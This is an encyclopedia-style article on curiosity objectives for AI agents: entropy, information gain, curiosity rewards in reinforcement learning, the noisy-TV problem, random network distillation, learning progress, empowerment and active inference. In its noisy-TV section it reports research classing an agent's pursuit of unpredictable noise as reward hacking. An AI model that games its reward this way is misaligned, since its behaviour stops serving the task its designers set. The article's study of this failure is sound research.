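# Curiosity in AI agents: information-seeking objectives and their effect on people

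## What curiosity means for an artificial agent

In artificial intelligence, curiosity means a family of methods that make a machine seek information as well as, or instead of, completing a task. The idea came from psychology, where curiosity is roughly a desire to know. Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues turned it into a reward for learning machines in the early 1990s, and researchers have since built it into game-playing programs, robots, recommendation systems and assistants that talk to people. The methods share a few definitions from probability theory, and an agent's behaviour depends heavily on which of the defined quantities it pursues.

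An agent here is any system that takes in observations, holds beliefs about things it cannot observe directly, and chooses actions. In the usual description, given by Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, the agent treats its observations as the probabilistic results of hidden causes. Its model of how those causes produce what it observes is called a generative model. Each new observation changes the agent's beliefs, which guide its next action. For a chat assistant, the observations are the words a person types. The hidden causes include the person's goals, knowledge and tastes, and the assistant's beliefs about these make up its user model. Its actions include replying and asking a question.

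An artificial agent has to choose between using what it already knows (exploitation) and finding out more (exploration). Suppose a delivery robot knows a route that takes 10 minutes and finds a second that always takes either 5 minutes or 20, with equal odds. For a single trip, the known route is better because the expected time for the other is 12.5 minutes. For a hundred trips, the robot should try the second route once. The trial takes 2.5 minutes longer on average, but there is a 50% chance that it reveals a saving of 5 minutes on each of the remaining 99 trips, for an expected net saving of 245 minutes. The editorial *Active learning and decision making* similarly describes an agent temporarily giving up a valuable action to learn about more uncertain paths that may be more rewarding.

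### The psychological background

Psychologists have not agreed on a definition of curiosity, as *Curiosity Is Contagious* notes, but two accounts have shaped research on curiosity in machines. Daniel Berlyne, whose research in the 1950s began the experimental study of curiosity, held that certain properties of a stimulus arouse it, including novelty, complexity, uncertainty and conflict (Sun, Qian and Miao, 2022, *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity*). A stimulus is less novel the more often and the more recently a person has met something similar. Conflict arises when a stimulus prompts several responses that cannot all be right. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, proposed that curiosity is a form of deprivation that arises when a person notices a gap in what they know and wants to close it.

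Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, compare the two accounts by writing each as a product. In Berlyne's theory, curiosity grows with the uncertainty among competing responses multiplied by their average strength. In the information-gap theory, it grows with the uncertainty about a question multiplied by the attention the question gets. Both products are small when a person knows almost nothing about the question or already knows the answer. For example, if the question is which planet is the hottest, someone who knows no astronomy is very uncertain but has no strong candidates, and someone who knows that it is Venus has no uncertainty left. Someone hesitating between Venus and Mercury is more curious than either. In experiments with trivia questions, curiosity does peak when people are moderately confident that they know the answer.

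### Measuring uncertainty, surprise and learning

Both products need a number for uncertainty, and the usual choice is the entropy of Claude Shannon's information theory. Write $\theta$ for the thing the agent does not know and $p(\theta)$ for the probability it gives to each possibility. The entropy of that belief is

$$H(\theta) = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,\log_2 p(\theta).$$

The unit is the bit. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and a certainty has none.

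Surprise, which technical papers often call surprisal, belongs to a single observation $y$:

$$S(y) = -\log_2 p(y).$$

An observation with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10 bits. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) explain in *Novelty or Surprise?* that entropy is the average surprise over everything the agent might observe. They also distinguish surprise, which depends on a comparison with an expectation, from novelty, which depends on a comparison with memory. A colleague who turns up on a beach abroad, for example, is surprising but not novel.

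To measure learning, the agent has to compare two beliefs. The Kullback-Leibler divergence does this for any pair of probability distributions $q$ and $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{\theta} q(\theta)\,\log_2 \frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Information gain is the divergence between the agent's belief after an observation and its belief before:

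$$IG(y) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid y)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

It measures how much the observation changed the belief. Some authors call it Bayesian surprise, which is easy to confuse with the surprise defined above.

An agent must choose its action $a$ before it sees the result, so what it can plan with is an average over the possible observations, the expected information gain:

$$EIG(a) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid y,a)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid Y,a) = H(Y \mid a) - H(Y \mid \theta,a).$$

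Here $Y$ is the observation before the agent has seen it. The middle form is how much the agent expects its uncertainty about $\theta$ to fall. The last form is the unpredictability of the observation minus the unpredictability that would remain if the agent already knew $\theta$. This quantity is the mutual information between the observation and $\theta$. According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956 as a criterion for choosing experiments. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes it as still the most common choice and typically the best-performing one.

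None of these quantities depends on what the agent will do with its knowledge. Value of information does. If $U(d,\theta)$ is the payoff of decision $d$ when the truth is $\theta$, then

$$VOI(a) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid a)\,\max_{d}\, \mathbb{E}\big[U(d,\theta) \mid y,a\big] \;-\; \max_{d}\, \mathbb{E}\big[U(d,\theta)\big].$$

The first term is the payoff the agent expects if it observes first and then makes its best decision. The second is the payoff it expects if it makes its best decision now, without observing. The robot's trial trip had a value of information of 247.5 minutes and a cost of 2.5 minutes.

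### A question and a coin toss

Suppose half of an assistant's users want a short answer and half want a full explanation. Before answering, the assistant can ask which one the user wants. Users sometimes misread the question or reply in a hurry, so assume their reply matches what they want 90% of the time.

Before asking, the assistant has 1 bit of uncertainty about the user. If the user answers "short", the assistant's belief that this is a short-answer user rises from 50% to 90%, and the remaining entropy is

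$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 \text{ bits}.$$

The answer "full" leaves the same amount by symmetry. The question therefore yields 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the user.

Now suppose the assistant asks the user to toss a coin and report the result. Heads and tails are equally likely, so either report carries 1 bit of surprise. But both types of user are equally likely to get heads, so the assistant's belief stays at 50% and it gains 0 bits of information about the user.

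| The assistant asks the user to | Surprise of the reply | Information about the user | Unexplained remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| say which kind of answer they want | 1 bit | 0.531 bits | 0.469 bits |
| toss a coin | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The rows add up because the surprise of any observation is the sum of two parts. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* identifies them as the information gain and the uncertainty that remains after the agent has revised its beliefs. For the coin, all of the surprise is remaining uncertainty.

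An event can therefore be surprising without teaching the agent anything. The two replies are equally surprising, so an agent that seeks surprise has no reason to prefer the question to the coin. Barto and colleagues give the standard illustration, a television showing static. Every frame is highly improbable and therefore very surprising, yet a viewer soon has nothing left to learn from it. Agents with a badly chosen reward can get stuck in front of such a screen, which reinforcement-learning researchers call the noisy-TV problem. Surprise and learning are easy to confuse because the everyday word "surprise" covers both ideas. Modirshanechi and colleagues count 18 mathematical definitions of surprise in the literature and ask what surprises a person who opens the curtains on unforecast snow. The person might be surprised because the prediction was wrong, or because the forecast now deserves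 less trust.

The figure of 0.531 bits depends on the assistant's own model, and Rainforth and colleagues warn that the method is only as good as the match between the model and the world. If users in fact answer correctly 60% of the time, the question is worth 0.029 bits, and an assistant that still assumes 90% will be far too confident after the answer. An observation can also increase uncertainty. Suppose the assistant asks twice, with independent errors, and the user answers "short" and then "full". The assistant's belief in "short" goes from 90% back to 50%. The second answer has an information gain of 0.737 bits because the belief moved a long way, but the entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit. Information gain and entropy reduction are equal only on average.

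Information gain also has a weakness that surprise lacks. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) calls it "posterior stubbornness": the more evidence a belief rests on, the less any new observation changes it. After five answers of "short", the assistant is 99.998% sure of the user's preference. If the user then changes their mind and says "full", the figure drops only to 99.98%. The new answer is very surprising, yet the assistant learns almost nothing from it because its model allows for mistaken answers but not for changes of mind.

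Value of information gives yet another ranking. Suppose the right kind of reply is worth 1 to the user and the wrong kind 0. The assistant can expect 0.5 without asking and 0.9 after asking, so the question is worth 0.4 and the coin toss is worth nothing. Now suppose that a user who wants a short answer but gets a full explanation reads only the first line and is almost as happy, so that this outcome is worth 0.95 instead of 0. The full explanation is then the best reply whatever the user says, so the question's value of information is zero, even though it still yields 0.531 bits.

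### Behaviour, objective and feeling

People use the word curiosity for behaviour that gathers information, for an objective that rewards gathering it, and for an emotion. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) summarises *PACE*, a model of human memory that separates these. Besides a stage for forming predictions, the model has separate stages for appraising the value of information, experiencing curiosity, and exploring.

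An agent's behaviour alone is weak evidence of its objective. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical agents investigating a new material. One generates varied hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. The other predicts how each candidate experiment would turn out under each hypothesis and runs the most informative one. Both collect data, but the paper defines curiosity by the computation inside the system, and calls only the second agent curious because expected learning determines what it does next. *Decision, Inference, and Information* reports that researchers have formalised curiosity as the drive to maximise expected information gain. Such an objective is often an intrinsic reward, which the agent gives itself for learning or exploring, added to the extrinsic reward from the task or from people. Active inference, a theory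 from neuroscience, includes the same drive in a score called expected free energy.

Psychologists disagree about how curiosity feels, even in people. Loewenstein describes it as a kind of deprivation, but *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* reports that many researchers doubt that it is unpleasant. Noordewier (2020) attributes the variation to the relative strength of two motives, a wish to end the discomfort of not knowing and a wish to discover something. The formulas above don't include feelings, so an agent can maximise expected information gain whether or not it feels anything.

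A separate distinction concerns why an agent wants the information. Instrumental curiosity seeks knowledge because it helps with some other goal, as when a person checks share prices before investing. Terminal curiosity seeks it for its own sake. *Curiosity or savouring?* gives the example of someone scrolling through Instagram with no purpose in mind. For an artificial agent the difference can be written down:

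$$\text{score}(a) = \text{expected task payoff}(a) + \beta \cdot EIG(a).$$

The weight $\beta$ is the curiosity coefficient. An agent with $\beta = 0$ can still be instrumentally curious, and under the first set of payoffs above it will ask its question because the answer improves its reply. An agent with a positive $\beta$ will ask too, so we cannot tell the two apart by watching them ask once. They can differ under the second set of payoffs, where the answer cannot change the reply and only the agent with terminal curiosity has a reason to want it.

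### Why a person is an unusual thing to be curious about

Answering a question takes a person's time and attention and may reduce their privacy, whereas a sample of a new material loses nothing when an experiment on it fails. Expected information gain doesn't account for these losses, and it is never negative. In the two-type example, the first question yields an expected 0.531 bits, repeating it yields 0.211, and asking a third time after two matching answers still yields 0.030. An agent that counts only bits therefore always has some reason to ask again. Because the person bears the losses, whether a question is worth asking depends on that person's interests as well as on what the agent would learn.

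People may also prefer not to know the answer to a question. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, point out that people often turn down free medical tests that would help them decide on treatment, although standard economic theory holds that information can never hurt, since anyone can ignore it. In their theory, learning something draws attention to it, so people avoid information about things they dislike thinking about. One finding from five experiments by Golman and colleagues, with 2,361 participants, was that people wanted an answer more when the question had come up more recently, even though the answer was of no practical use to them. An assistant that asks about someone's health or performance at work draws their attention to it, however they reply.

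Rainforth and colleagues note that the usual set-up takes the belief about $\theta$ before an experiment to be independent of which experiment the agent chooses. That is reasonable when the agent is studying a mineral, but less so when it is questioning a user. A user who had no view about the length of an answer may form one on being asked, and the wording of the question may determine what that view is. In the extreme case, a question so leading that it made every user prefer short answers would reduce the assistant's uncertainty about their preference to zero, but the assistant would have learned nothing about what they wanted before it asked.

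## Curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and receives a reward, which is a single number. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so as to raise the sum of its future rewards. Researchers who want a curious agent usually keep the learning algorithm and change only the reward:

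$$r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t.$$

Here $e_t$ is the extrinsic reward from the task, $i_t$ is the intrinsic reward and $\beta$ is the curiosity coefficient. The score in the previous section used expected information gain, which an agent has to calculate before it acts. An agent normally receives a curiosity reward after it acts and sees the result, and over many attempts it learns which actions tend to earn one.

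The bonus matters most when task rewards are sparse. An agent that never reaches a reward scores zero whatever it does, so the training algorithm can't use its score to improve its behavior. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents in a virtual maze of nine rooms, where the only reward was 1 point for reaching the farthest room. Agents without a curiosity bonus never reached that room, while agents with the bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

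Curiosity does not remove the difficulty altogether. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes a pit in Super Mario Bros. that takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. If each of 15 presses had to be one particular choice among 14 actions, random play would succeed about once in $10^{17}$ attempts. The paper's curious agent never crossed the pit either, because it had never seen the far side and so had never earned a bonus there.

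Choosing $\beta$ is difficult because the intrinsic reward comes in arbitrary units and shrinks as the agent learns. In a side experiment on five Atari games with sparse rewards, Burda and colleagues gave the game score a weight of 1 and the curiosity bonus a weight of 0.01, and the bonus improved the score in four of the five. They also divided rewards by a running estimate of the rewards' spread, which keeps the bonus on a similar scale from one game to the next.

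### Prediction error

The oldest formula rewards the agent for being wrong. In the design that Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990, a second network, the world model, learns to predict the agent's next input, and the intrinsic reward is proportional to its error. Later versions mostly use the squared distance between the predicted state $\hat s_{t+1}$ and the real one:

$$i_t = \lVert \hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

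As the model improves, the reward for familiar situations fades. The agent gets "bored" with them, as *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) puts it, and turns to parts of the environment that it still predicts badly. The formula measures surprise in the sense of the previous section. If the model predicts a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the squared error equals $-\log p(s_{t+1})$ apart from a constant and a scaling factor.

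When the input is an image, predicting every pixel is hard and mostly pointless. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It will never predict the position of each leaf, so its prediction error and curiosity reward stay high, although the leaves are irrelevant to what it does. They wanted the agent to predict only what it can control or what can affect it, such as a vehicle that someone else is driving.

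Their solution compresses each image into a short list of numbers, its features $\phi(s)$, and trains two networks on these. The inverse model $g$ looks at the features before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. The forward model $f$ starts from the features before the action, together with the action itself, and predicts the features after it. The error of the forward model is the reward:

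$$\hat a_t = g\big(\phi(s_t),\phi(s_{t+1})\big), \qquad \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) = f\big(\phi(s_t),a_t\big), \qquad i_t = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale. The features come from training the inverse model. Moving leaves don't help it to guess the agent's action, so the features have no reason to include them. The same logic can also drop things that matter. Another driver's car may be dangerous, but if the agent's actions don't influence it, the inverse model has little use for it.

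In 2017, researchers tested curious agents in a three-dimensional maze from the game Doom. With the goal 270 steps away, an agent curious about image features reached it in every run, and the same agent without curiosity never did. At 350 steps, the feature-based agent succeeded in two thirds of its runs, while an agent curious about raw pixels always failed. When the researchers replaced 40% of the image with white noise in the 270-step maze, the feature-based agent still got a perfect score and the pixel-based agent struggled.

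Burda and colleagues then trained agents on curiosity alone, without the game score, in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. With inverse-model features, the agents collected more game points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. They also learned to stay alive, since dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. The researchers attribute much of this success to game designers, who design games so that players see new things as they progress. In games where points had little to do with novelty, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

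### The noisy TV in numbers

Schmidhuber recognized by 1991 that an agent rewarded for its prediction errors will seek out whatever is inherently unpredictable. For example, suppose a screen shows either a cat or a dog, at random, each time the agent looks. The agent starts by treating every possible frequency of cats and dogs as equally likely, then updates its belief as it watches. Beside the screen is a switch that always turns on a lamp, and the agent starts with the same uncertainty about how often the switch works.

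The table gives values in bits for the next look at the screen or the next press of the switch, assuming half the pictures so far have been cats. Learning progress here means how much less surprising a picture becomes after the model learns from it.

| Looks or presses so far | Surprise at the lamp | Surprise at the screen | Expected information gain from the screen | Learning progress from the screen |
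| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.279 | 0.415 |
| 10 | 0.126 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.107 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0007 | 0.0014 |

An agent rewarded for surprise stops looking at the lamp and watches the screen forever, because each look gives it 1 bit of surprise. An agent rewarded for information gain or learning progress gets almost no further reward from the screen once it has learned that cats and dogs are about equally common.

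Burda and colleagues did not see the problem in their games, so they recreated the thought experiment by putting a television in the nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently with enough training. Inverse-model features did not help. A changed picture is good evidence that the agent pressed the remote control, so the features encode the picture, which the forward model cannot predict.

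*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies this behaviour as reward hacking, since the agent raises its total reward by doing something with no value of information. To fix this, the paper proposes potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in the error instead of the error itself, so when the agent looks away, it loses the reward it gained by looking.

### Novelty and random network distillation

Another way to avoid the trap is to have the agent predict something that contains no randomness. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, did this with two networks. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor network $\hat f$ learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations that the agent encounters. The reward is its error on the newest one:

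$$i_t = \lVert \hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2.$$

The target's output for a given image is always the same, so the predictor can learn it. The error is large for images unlike any the agent has seen and small for familiar ones, so it can stand in for a count of visits. When an environment has few enough states to count, researchers have used rewards such as $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, but in a video game the agent will see most exact images only once. The predictor learns nothing about how the environment works, because the numbers it predicts are arbitrary.

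The method became well known for its results on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. It was the first method to beat the game's average human score without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The table gives final average scores for six games that are hard to explore.

| Game | Random network distillation | Prediction error | No curiosity | Average human |
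| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The gains are concentrated in three games. Curiosity made little difference on Gravitar and Solaris, and on Pitfall! no agent found any positive reward. The comparison with prediction error is fairly well controlled, because Burda and colleagues changed only what the network had to predict. It also revealed an unplanned case of the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent is drawn to randomness it cannot predict. To stop agents from memorising sequences of moves, the experiments sometimes repeated the previous action at random. In Montezuma's Revenge, the prediction-error agent ended up going back and forth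 between two rooms, because near the doorway it could not tell whether one more step would take it across.

Random network distillation explores nearby options well but doesn't handle long plans. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the last two doors block the exit. The agent has to leave easier doors shut to save keys for those two, and it rarely found that strategy. Once it had collected the points it knew how to get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a rolling skull, probably because such moments were rare in its experience. This behavior is harmless in a game but could be harmful in some other places where an agent might explore.

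*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies two further drawbacks, which are that the random network needs careful initialisation and that the reward disappears over time as the predictor gets good at unfamiliar images too. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies the method by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution, which makes the bonus more consistent and easier to analyse. Seeking novelty does not fully solve the problem of noise either. Pathak and colleagues point out that counting visits fails in front of the moving leaves because every arrangement of them is a new state.

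### Information gain about the environment

Information gain avoids the trap in principle, as the cat-and-dog table shows. To use it as a reward, the agent needs a belief about how its environment works. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, let $\theta$ stand for the weights of the network that predicts the next state, and reward the agent for the change in its belief about them:

$$r_t = e_t + \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid h_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\,\Vert\,p(\theta \mid h_t)\big).$$

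Here $h_t$ is everything the agent has experienced so far, and $\eta$ has the same role as $\beta$. The bonus, averaged over the possible next states, is the expected information gain from the previous section.

Calculating the bonus exactly is impractical for a neural network because it would require considering every possible setting of the weights. VIME approximates it by giving each weight a normal distribution with its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. After each step, it calculates how the new observation would change $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and measures the size of the change. If a weight's mean moves by $\Delta\mu$ and $\sigma$ stays the same, that weight adds $\Delta\mu^2/2\sigma^2$ to the bonus. The same shift in the mean therefore adds more to the bonus when $\sigma$ is small, which means the estimate of that weight had little uncertainty.

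The tests of VIME used simulated control problems that rewarded the agent only on success, such as driving a weak car out of a valley or making a two-legged "cheetah" run forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal, and VIME did significantly better. Counting visits would have been impractical in such tasks. For one simulated walker, splitting each of the 26 state and action dimensions into just 10 intervals would give a table with $10^{26}$ entries.

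The method's performance depends on the approximation. Treating the weights as independent leaves out any belief that links them, so the measured change can differ from the true one. VIME also divides each bonus by the typical size of recent ones, so the bonus does not shrink away as it should in theory, and the agent goes where it learns most compared with its recent experience. In the 270-step Doom maze, Pathak and colleagues report an average score of 46% for VIME against 100% for their own method, but the two methods ran on different learning algorithms and the VIME figure came from another group's experiments. Burda and colleagues say that rewards based on information gain are hard to scale to many copies of a game running in parallel.

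### Learning progress

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the first proposed solution to the noisy-TV problem back to Schmidhuber in 1991. Instead of rewarding errors, it rewards a fall in errors. In the notation of probabilities,

$$i_t = \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t,\theta_{\text{new}}) - \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t,\theta_{\text{old}}),$$

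where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ are the world model before and after it learns from the step. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes the same idea as seeking data that the agent is learning to compress. The drive maximises how interesting the data are, which the paper equates with "the steepness of the learning curve". Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed it further in the 2000s.

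Schmidhuber tested the principle in an environment with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others followed fixed rules. A separate network estimated how reliable the world model's predictions were, and the agent's reward was the change in that estimate. The agent's errors on the predictable reactions fell up to 10 times faster than with random exploration, which kept wasting time on states where there was nothing to learn.

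Learning progress is close to information gain, and Houthooft and colleagues show that under ideal conditions Schmidhuber's compression version is the same divergence with its two beliefs swapped. The two measures differ when the learner is limited. If a screen shows pictures that follow a secret code, a perfect reasoner could work out the code and would gain a lot of information by watching. A small network that can never work it out makes no progress, so it gets no learning-progress reward for watching and moves on. For the same reason, an agent rewarded for learning progress tends to take up easy material before hard material.

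Despite these advantages, the best-known methods of 2017 and 2018 did not use learning progress. The first reason is that measuring it takes a lot of computation. The formula compares two versions of the model for every step the agent takes, so the agent has to train the model and test it again each time. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

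The second problem is statistical noise, since progress is usually a small difference between two large and variable numbers. Suppose an agent compares its average error over the last 100 attempts with its average over the previous 100. If single errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of about 0.07, which hides a real improvement of 0.02. For that improvement to equal two standard deviations, the agent would need about 5,000 attempts in each group, and by then it may have learned the material or moved on.

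### Empowerment

Some intrinsic rewards have nothing to do with knowledge. Empowerment measures how much influence an agent's actions have on what happens next:

$$\mathrm{Emp}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S_{t+1};A_t \mid s_t = s),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and the agent may pick its actions with any probabilities $p(a)$. A room with four doors to four different places has an empowerment of 2 bits. If all the doors lead to the same corridor, it has none. Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, describe it as the opposite flow of information to curiosity, running from the agent to the environment.

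An agent can have empowerment even when it has no information to gain. If it already knows all four channels on a television, watching them teaches it nothing new, but the remote control still gives it 2 bits of empowerment because it can choose any of the four. If the remote control instead picks a picture at random, the agent has no influence over the screen and its empowerment is zero. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) reports promising signs that a reward inspired by empowerment can also lead agents to explore, but does not establish that it can replace information gain.

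### Six rewards compared

It is hard to tell which reward is best from studies of single methods, because each tends to use its own tasks and learning algorithm. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, used the same learning algorithm throughout and varied the reward. Their agents moved around computer-generated networks of 100 states, counted what happened after each action, and used the counts to estimate the probability of each outcome and plan ahead. The networks were mazes with four kinds of room: sink rooms, which are easy to enter from elsewhere; source rooms, which have exits to many distant places; stochastic rooms, where actions sometimes lead to a random neighbouring state; and neutral rooms, which have no special property.

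The table describes the six rewards and where each agent spent its time once it knew a maze containing one room of each kind.

| Reward | High when the agent | Behaviour after learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | reaches a rarely visited state | visits all states about equally |
| Surprise | sees a transition it thought unlikely | stays mostly in the stochastic room |
| Information gain | changes its estimated probabilities a lot | wanders at random, as the reward has run out |
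| Empowerment | reaches a state with many predictable options | stays mostly in the source room |
| Maximum occupancy principle | sees an unlikely transition or takes an unlikely action | much like surprise, with more random movement |
| Successor-predecessor exploration | reaches a state that is hard to reach from elsewhere | visits all states fairly equally |

The study scored each agent on how many states it failed to discover, how inaccurate its model of the environment was, and how unevenly it visited the states. On average across 135 classes of environment, with 100 examples of each, agents seeking information gain discovered the most states and built the most accurate models, while agents seeking novelty visited states most evenly. The pattern held when the researchers hid an extrinsic reward in the maze. Agents seeking information gain were quickest to find a reward present from the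 start, but novelty-seeking agents were quicker to find one that appeared unannounced after 2,000 steps.

No reward worked best in every environment. In one set of mazes with a sink, novelty was among the best rewards for discovery when the other states formed a single line, but among the worst when they branched like a tree, because the agent kept returning to rare states without trying every path. Agents rewarded for surprise did well at discovery and model building, even though they later got stuck in the stochastic room. Empowerment did badly throughout. An agent doesn't know the effects of actions it hasn't tried, so unexplored places seem to offer no control, and the agent avoids them. Gruaz and colleagues note that earlier work on empowerment mostly assumed an agent that already knew its environment.

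A simple mixture did best overall:

$$i_t = \alpha \cdot \text{information gain} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{novelty}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or 0.75, the agents almost always scored close to the best single reward on every measure. The authors conclude that novelty and information gain are the two main axes of curiosity. *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) instead treats novelty and surprise as two points on one continuous scale.

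Two rewards can be closely correlated early in training and still lead to different behavior later, which matters for anyone trying to identify an agent's reward from data. While a randomly moving agent was still learning its maze, its surprise and information-gain rewards had a correlation of at least 0.87, yet agents that pursued one ended up behaving quite differently from agents that pursued the other.

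These agents had perfect memory and environments small enough to represent in a table, and the researchers tuned how randomly the agents acted for each combination of reward, measure and environment. The ranking is good evidence about the rewards themselves, but it doesn't account for the difficulty of estimating them from images with neural networks.

### Work since 2025

Much of the recent work has focused on estimation. Researchers have also used curiosity bonuses to train language models, but the old problem of noise remains. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls robust exploration in the presence of noise an open problem, and warns that if a method takes long to recognise noise, the noise will dominate its early exploration. It proposes a new way to monitor learning progress.

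*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compares novelty, information gain and empowerment in small tabular worlds and in Dreamer, an agent that learns a compressed model of its environment from images. Information gain led to more thorough exploration than novelty in both. For Dreamer, the paper measures information gain as the divergence between the model's estimate of the current state after an image and its prediction beforehand. This takes little computation, but it measures information about the current state, not about the rules of the environment. It could stay near 1 bit forever in front of the cat-and-dog screen, because the model has to encode which animal is showing.

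The most direct attack on the cost of learning progress is by Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*. They use a sequence model, the type of network behind language models, which can improve its predictions by reading a history of observations without any change to its weights. To find out what one observation taught the model, they hide it from the history and check how much worse the model predicts everything that came later:

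$$i_t = \sum_{k>t} \Big[\log p(s_k \mid \text{history}) - \log p(s_k \mid \text{history without } s_t)\Big].$$

The method works best when each trial is a separate experiment, with a result that depends on the action and the unknown rules but not on the previous result. For that case they prove that, on average, this reward is never more than the true information gain, learning progress is never less, and both approach it as data accumulate. In the cat-and-dog table, learning progress is likewise above information gain in every row.

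Their experiments cover three tasks: estimating an unknown function from measurements, breaking codes in the game Mastermind, and discovering the rules of a simulated alchemy set. In Mastermind without noise, an agent rewarded for surprise did about as well as one trained directly on the task. The researchers then added a colour that scrambled the feedback whenever the agent used it, and the surprise-seeking agent did worse than random guessing. Agents trained with learning progress or the new reward still performed well. The results were similar in the other two tasks, and in function estimation the surprise-seeking agent got steadily worse as training raised its reward.

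Most environments are not a series of separate experiments. For the general case, Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward computed from a finite number of such predictions equals information gain on average in every environment. This is because an observation can improve later predictions without teaching the agent any rules. Seeing where a ball is now helps an agent predict where it will be a moment later, even if the agent already knows all the physics involved. In practice, the sequence model's predictions can also become less reliable on the unusual histories that a curious agent produces, because the model learns from histories of random actions.

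## Information seeking in active inference

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience, developed mainly by Karl Friston, which treats perception and action as two ways of keeping a quantity called free energy low. An agent that follows the theory scores its plans by their expected free energy, which already includes expected information gain, so it needs no separate curiosity bonus. Supporters see this as an advantage over reinforcement learning, where researchers add the bonus by hand. The literature uses natural logarithms, so information is measured in nats instead of bits (1 bit is about 0.693 nats).

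### From free energy to expected free energy

The agent's generative model $p(y,s)$ gives the probability of each combination of an observation $y$ and a hidden state $s$. After an observation, Bayes' rule would give the ideal belief $p(s\mid y)$, but computing it exactly is usually too hard. The agent instead keeps an approximate belief $q(s)$ and adjusts it to minimise the variational free energy:

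$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[\ln q(s) - \ln p(y,s)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid y)\big) - \ln p(y).$$

The divergence is never negative, so $F$ is never smaller than the surprise, $-\ln p(y)$. The agent cannot change the surprise of something it has already observed, so it lowers $F$ by bringing its belief closer to the ideal one. The same quantity also splits in another way:

$$F = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big)}_{\text{complexity}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[\ln p(y\mid s)\big]}_{\text{accuracy}}.$$

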